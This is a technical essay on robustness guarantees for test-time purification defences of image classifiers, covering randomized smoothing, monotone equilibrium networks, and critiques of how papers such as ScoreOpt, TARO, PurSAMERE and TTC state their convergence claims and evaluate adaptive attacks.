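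The theory uses a hypothetical ideal classifier that labels images as well as a person does and keeps the same label under any change of size up to τ. Let κ be the autoencoder's error on the clean image. Suppose the attacker's change and the purifier's change are each at most (τ − κ)/2, and the autoencoder rebuilds the purified image with an error of at most κ. By the triangle inequality, the rebuilt image is within τ of the clean one, so the ideal classifier still labels it correctly. If the real classifier's label for every code matches the ideal classifier's label for the decoded image, the final label is also correct.

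For MNIST digits, Yang and colleagues cite 85/255 as an ℓ∞ change that people tolerate. If τ is 85/255, the guaranteed radius is at most 42.5/255, slightly less than the 50/255 they use in their attacks, though it could be larger because people may tolerate larger changes. The theorem shows that a suitable purifier exists, but not that the loop finds the required change. Nobody can compute τ or check that the two classifiers match for every code.

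Their evidence for CIFAR-10 is therefore empirical, a robust accuracy of 57.15% under BPDA at 8/255. Smoothing could certify the complete system, but it would be slow. Their run of 32 steps on 256 images took 17.65 seconds, and at that speed 100,000 noisy copies of one image would take almost two hours.

### Loops with a single stable end point

The second method builds convergence and stability into the model. An equilibrium network has no fixed stack of layers. Its internal state z is the solution of an equation such as

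z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b),

where x is the image, W, U and b are trained, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A solver finds z by iteration, so classifying an image always involves a loop.

Without limits on W, the equation may have several solutions or none. For example, if z is a single number, W = 1.5, U = 1 and b = 0, then both z = 0 and z = 0.2 satisfy the equation for x = −0.1, so the result depends on where the solver starts. For x = 0.1, no solution exists.

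Monotone operator equilibrium networks, which Winston and Kolter introduced in 2020, rule this out by requiring that

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every vector v,

with a margin m above zero. The designer can guarantee this by writing W as (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ and training A and B freely. In one dimension, the condition is simply W ≤ 1 − m. Large negative weights are allowed, even though the plain iteration z ← ReLU(Wz + Ux + b) may then oscillate.

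A different iteration always converges:

z ← ReLU(z − η((I − W)z − Ux − b)).

If L is the norm of I − W, each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most √(1 − 2ηm + η²L²). This factor is below 1 for every η between 0 and 2m/L², so the iteration has exactly one fixed point and converges to it geometrically from any starting state.

The same margin limits how far the attacker can move the fixed point. Let Δx be the change in the image and Δz the change in the solution. Because of the shape of ReLU, ‖Δz‖² is at most Δzᵀ(WΔz + UΔx). Moving the W term to the left and using the margin gives m‖Δz‖² ≤ ‖Δz‖ · ‖U‖ · ‖Δx‖, so

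‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m) ‖Δx‖.

This is the stability that a proof through convergence needs, with K = ‖U‖/m for every image. If ‖U‖ = 1 and m = 0.5, the state moves at most twice as far as the image. Suppose that the top score leads every other score by at least 3, and that each lead changes by at most 2 per unit of movement in the state. Each lead then shrinks by at most 4 per unit of movement in the image, so the label is certified within an ℓ2 distance of 0.75. The known convergence rate also bounds the error from stopping the solver early, and this bound can be subtracted from the lead.

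#### Tighter bounds and rounding errors

A bound that holds for every image is often loose for a particular one. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) measures distances in the state with adjustable weights, which allows a larger set of networks than the original condition. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) argues that equilibrium networks suit more elaborate certification methods because they are relatively small. The equation y = ReLU(t) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ t and y(y − t) = 0, so an optimiser can search for the worst label gap among all solutions in the perturbation ball without running the solver.

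Interval bounds track whole sets of states, an idea related to *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose that z = ReLU(0.5z + x) and x can be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. If z starts between 0 and 4, one step puts it between 0.8 and 3.2, and the next between 1.2 and 2.8. The bounds converge to 1.6 and 2.4, which are the smallest and largest solutions.

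Intervals can also be much too wide, because they ignore how z depends on x. With W = −0.5, the true solutions run from 0.53 to 0.80, but the interval settles at 0.27 to 1.07, three times as wide. With W = −5, the solution is still unique, but the interval calculation does not converge to a useful bound. Certifying with intervals therefore requires tighter limits on the weights than monotonicity does.

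The guarantee must also hold if the computer rounds the weights to save memory. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) proves that the network keeps a unique solution and geometric convergence if the norm of the change in W is less than m. The margin m shrinks by at most that norm, so if m = 0.5 and ‖U‖ = 1, a change of norm 0.1 lowers m to 0.4 at worst and raises K from 2 to at most 2.5.

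These results are weak evidence about accuracy on difficult images. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* uses a single-layer network on MNIST with weights of 3 to 32 bits. Its experiments test whether the threshold predicts convergence, not how many labels the network can certify, so they give no figure to compare with the 70.7% that smoothing certifies on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5.

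### What each certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, so a company that runs ScoreOpt once on each image gets no guarantee. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%. However, the defender can smooth an existing purifier without knowing its weights or changing its objective.

An equilibrium network gives a deterministic guarantee for one run of the solver, without added noise. But the guarantee requires a condition that the designer must build into the model, and most purifiers cannot meet it. For a loop that follows the gradient of J, the corresponding condition is strong convexity, which a realistic image prior is unlikely to satisfy. Equilibrium networks are somewhat less restricted, because the term B − Bᵀ allows updates that are not the gradient of any function, but they must also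 have a single solution for each image.

Even then, a stable solution may lie close to a decision boundary, as in the convex double well. Stability yields a useful certificate only when the lead in the scores is large compared with K.

To test whether an existing loop helps, a defender can certify the static model and the defended system with the same σ and the same number of copies. If certified accuracy is no higher with the loop, the loop has not made the classifier better at handling Gaussian noise. It might still help against small perturbations without added noise, but the certificate would not be evidence of that.

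## How the authors of defences describe the missing guarantee

Most defences with a test-time loop come without a certificate, so readers depend on the designers' own account of what they have shown. The plainest statement about convergence is in the last appendix of the ScoreOpt paper. Zhang and colleagues write that their experiments show the loop reaching "a certain local optimum" within a few steps, but that they "have not provided a theoretical convergence analysis" and leave the theory to future work.

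Their experiments do not quite establish that the final image is a local optimum either. The published curves plot classification accuracy against the number of steps. Accuracy can level off while the image is still changing, as long as the classifier keeps giving it the same label. To identify a local optimum, they would have to report the gradient and curvature of the objective at the final image, or at least show that small changes to that image raise the loss.

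### "Local maximum likelihood"

Zhang and colleagues describe ScoreOpt's target as "the points with the local maximum likelihood of the posterior distribution". They mean local maxima of the posterior, although "likelihood" usually means p(x′ | x) alone.

The loop lowers a computable bound with simplified weights instead of climbing the posterior itself, and the bound's lowest point can lie away from the posterior's peak. For example, if the true function is z² and the bound is z² + (z − 1)², the true minimum is at 0 but the bound's minimum is at ½. Zhang and colleagues also report that runs with few steps work well without the fidelity term, which saves time and memory. In that version the loop approximately climbs the prior alone. The derivation is principled in that each term has a stated purpose, but it does not establish where the loop ends.

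They also overstate earlier theory. They write that under certain conditions diffusion purification restores the clean image with high probability "in theory", and cite DiffPure as one of two sources. DiffPure's theorem only bounds the distance to the clean image, and the bound is never smaller than the original perturbation.

### An empirical defence with a moving target

In the limitations paragraph of *TARO*'s main text, Wesego and Rooshenas say that the defence slows inference and needs tuning for each type of attack. In an appendix, they add that TARO is an empirical defence without certified robustness, and that their theoretical arguments explain its behaviour but are not "formal robustness guarantees". They do not mention convergence in either passage.

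It is also unclear what TARO would converge to. At each step, the basic version denoises the current image at a low and a high noise level, then moves the image towards a target that combines the two results. With the published setting of 1.4, the target is 1.4 times the low-noise result minus 0.4 times the high-noise result.

The target changes at each step because the image has moved, new noise is drawn and the noise level has changed. A small loss therefore means only that the image is close to its current target, and the usual theorems about gradient descent on a fixed function do not apply. The paper's one formal proposition splits the target's expected squared error into bias and variance, but this does not determine where the loop ends.

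### The case for deterministic purification

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) argue in *PurSAMERE* that a purifier should always give the same output for the same image. The measured accuracy of a random purifier may depend on the attacker not knowing its random numbers. They cite tests by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which attackers who knew those numbers reduced the accuracy of four DiffPure variants to between 5% and 39%. A deterministic purifier does not depend on this secrecy. It also takes less computation to test, because the attacker does not need to average gradients over many runs.

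PurSAMERE's objective is essentially ScoreOpt's prior term divided by the noise variance. Its loop takes one step at each of 232 decreasing noise levels, averaging over four noise samples drawn from fixed seeds, and keeps the result within an ℓ2 distance of 2 to 3 from the received image.

The method also uses sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each step, the purifier moves the image a distance of 1.5 in the direction that raises the objective, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original position. This favours broad minima over narrow ones, which may come from errors in the trained network.

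Hoang and colleagues use "reliable" to mean that accuracy does not fall when the attacker learns the seeds. They write that testing with known seeds gives "a reliable lower bound on the adversarial accuracy". That makes sense as a comparison with attackers who know less, but accuracy under any particular attack is still an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack. Their attack uses BPDA with the identity function because they consider the loop and its projections hard to differentiate. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 200 does not correct the approximate gradient.

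The comparison with random purifiers also needs care, because testing with known seeds removes the protection they get from noise an attacker cannot predict. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the known-seed setting may be less practical. They also trained their classifier on purified images, so determinism alone may not explain their method's lead over other purifiers.

#### What the theorem recovers

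The "recovery" theorem in *PurSAMERE* is about recovering a peak in the data density, not the clean image. It assumes that the network's estimate of the gradient of the log density is linear throughout some region, that the log density is strongly concave there, and that its peak lies well inside. Under these assumptions, the point that minimises the objective within the region's interior approaches the peak very quickly as the noise level falls. The theorem does not show that 232 steps reach this minimiser.

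The region also has to be large. For a CIFAR-10 image at the smallest noise level in the experiments (0.01), it must extend more than 0.55 from the peak in every direction. That is about a third of the longest perturbation that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows, and a deep network is unlikely to stay linear over that distance.

Linearity is essential to the result. Hoang and colleagues show that for low noise, apart from a constant and a common factor, the objective is approximately

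‖s(x)‖² + 2 tr ∇s(x).

The first term is smallest where the density is level, and the second is lower where the log density curves downwards. If s is linear, the second term is constant and the minimum is at the peak. Otherwise the two terms can be smallest at different points.

The double well gives an example. Suppose the density is proportional to exp(−(z² − 1)²/4), which has peaks at −1 and 1. Then s = z − z³, and the expression becomes

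(z − z³)² + 2(1 − 3z²).

Its minima are near −1.46 and 1.46, where the density is 73% of its peak value. The boundary between the two basins is still at 0, so moving an input from 0.1 to −0.1 still flips the label. Hoang and colleagues call the theorem's conditions "idealized" and use the theorem to support an intuition about high-density regions.

### "False stability"

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, base their defence on a measurement. They add random noise n to an image x and record how far its embedding f moves:

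τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

With noise of up to 4/255 per pixel value, the embeddings of images attacked with PGD moved less than those of clean images. With stronger noise, they moved disproportionately far. Xing and colleagues call the small movement under weak noise "false stability", because the embedding seems settled even though the attack has put it in the wrong place.

Test-time counterattacks (TTC) is a defence that adds noise of up to 4/255 to the image and computes τ. If τ is at least 0.2, the classifier receives the noisy image. Otherwise, TTC adjusts the noise in a loop to push the embedding as far as possible from its starting position. The final perturbation is a weighted average over all steps, and in a two-step run the last step has 87% of the weight.

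This loop moves away from a suspect point but has no better point as its target. Xing and colleagues found that too many steps damage the image, and they recommend no more than three when the attack is unknown. Their experiments used two steps against a budget of 1/255 and five against 4/255, so choosing these settings required some knowledge of the attacker.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. Small noise n changes the embedding by about Jn, where J is the matrix of the encoder's first derivatives. They argue that an attack moves the image in directions to which the encoder is very sensitive, and that random noise has only a tiny component in those directions.

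That is not enough to explain why attacked images move less than clean ones. If each noise value is uniform between −a and a, the expected squared movement is

(a²/3) × (sum of the squared entries of J).

False stability therefore requires this sum to be smaller at the attacked image, but the direction of the attack does not guarantee this. The evidence for the effect is empirical, a measurement averaged over 100 images per dataset. Xing and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues had instead found attacked images to be *more* sensitive to small noise. Wu and colleagues worked with adversarially trained classifiers, so the effect may depend on the model or the attack.

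An attacker who knows about TTC can also try to keep τ above 0.2, so that the defence adds only random noise. In the paper's tests on 16 datasets, random noise alone gave an average robust accuracy of 3.86%, compared with 39.17% for TTC. Pursuing two goals at once would weaken the attack somewhat, but much of TTC's robustness depends on τ staying below 0.2.

Xing and colleagues state that their main tests assume the attacker does not know about the defence, and they warn in their limitations section that adaptive attacks can defeat test-time defences. They call TTC's gains "stable", meaning that results vary little between runs and hold across datasets.

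### Eight defences compared

The table lists what the designers say about the end point, how testers computed the attack gradient, and which weaknesses the designers report.

| Defence | What the loop changes | Steps | Account of the end point | Attack gradient | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN (2018) | Latent code | Usually 200, with 10 restarts | Different starts reach different local minima | BPDA, in a re-evaluation | Too many steps reproduce the attack |
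| ScoreOpt (2023) | Pixels | 3 to 20 | Local optimum, from experiments; no convergence theorem | BPDA; one-step approximation | Memory use; missing convergence analysis |
| CLIPure (2025) | Image embedding | 10 | One version oscillates | Loop derivatives missing | Revised paper concedes that the main tests were not adaptive |
| TTC (2025) | Pixels | 2 or 5 | Far from the initial embedding; first-order argument only | Main tests ignore the loop | Adaptive attacks; choice of steps; running time |
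| AAOpt (2025) | Pixels | 5 in a timing test | Probable clean image, given a learned model of attacks | One-step approximation; full loop in a later test | Depends on the attacks used in training |
| PurSAMERE (2026) | Pixels | 232 | Near a density peak; theorem for an idealised case | BPDA | Idealised theorem; no limitations section |
| TARO (2026) | Pixels | 3 to 20 | No convergence claim; proposition about the target's error | One-step approximation; full loop on 128 images | No certificate; running time; tuning |
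| ET3 (2026) | Pixels | Usually 2 | Theorem for one step with linear scores | BPDA and transfer | Long label lists can reduce clean accuracy |

The word "provable" in the title of the ET3 paper refers only to that one-step theorem, not to a certificate for the published system.

AAOpt's designers reported its weakness in a later paper, *TARO*, which presents a version that needs no model of attacks. The paper also says that in AAOpt's original tests, the attacker averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the defence, while the defence averaged its own output over more than 20. For *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas gave both sides 20 runs.

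Zhang and colleagues checked their approximate attack gradient against the exact one on a version of ScoreOpt with a single optimisation step. Under the ℓ∞ budget, attacks using either gradient succeeded on about 51% of images. This is good evidence that the approximation works for a one-step loop, but the main test of the approximate attack used 20 steps, and the errors of a one-step approximation can grow with the length of the loop.

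These examples suggest that the most useful admissions often appear far from the headline claims. *ScoreOpt* acknowledges its missing convergence analysis in an appendix, and *TARO* does the same for its missing certificate, while both abstracts report gains in robustness. The main text of *TARO* states that the defence is slow and needs tuning, but not that its designers regard the theory as intuition.

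### Whether a guarantee is necessary

On the strictest view, no defence should be called secure without a proof. CLIPure's collapse after testers corrected the gradient supports this caution. The relevant proof is a certificate that an attacker cannot change the label. If proof of convergence were required instead, the convex double well would pass even though an attacker can still flip its label, and an oscillating loop would fail even if its label never changed.

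A more permissive position is that strong adaptive tests are enough in practice. The best argument for it is that adversarial training also usually produces a network without a certificate, and researchers still treat that network's measured robustness as meaningful.

Wesego and Rooshenas write that CLIPure's failure does not mean defences that optimise at test time are "inherently ineffective", only that they need proper tests. Hoang and colleagues ask that a purifier withstand both strong adaptive attacks and attacks in which the attacker knows the random numbers.

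The comparison with adversarial training holds for the logic of the claim but less well for the evidence. Standard attacks suit an adversarially trained network because it is static, but a test-time loop can prevent them from finding a useful gradient. The same measured accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a new purifier than for the network, unless the purifier's tests are correspondingly more thorough.

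A third option is to treat these defences as promising but report them separately. RobustBench's rule has this effect because it excludes models that optimise during inference from the ranking. Croce and colleagues described the rule in 2022, and RobustBench may have changed it since. The reason for the rule still applies, because standard attacks can give misleading results when the model contains a loop.

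Excluding these defences also has a drawback, because without a shared ranking each group chooses its own attack and baselines. The ScoreOpt and TARO papers both list their purifiers beside adversarially trained networks, although the attack can compute exact gradients for the networks but has to approximate them for the purifiers. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test ScoreOpt on RobustBench because of memory use, but it would not have qualified anyway under the rule as Croce and colleagues describe it. A separate ranking could admit such defences if it required an attack on the full loop, the static model's accuracy under the same budget, and the running time.
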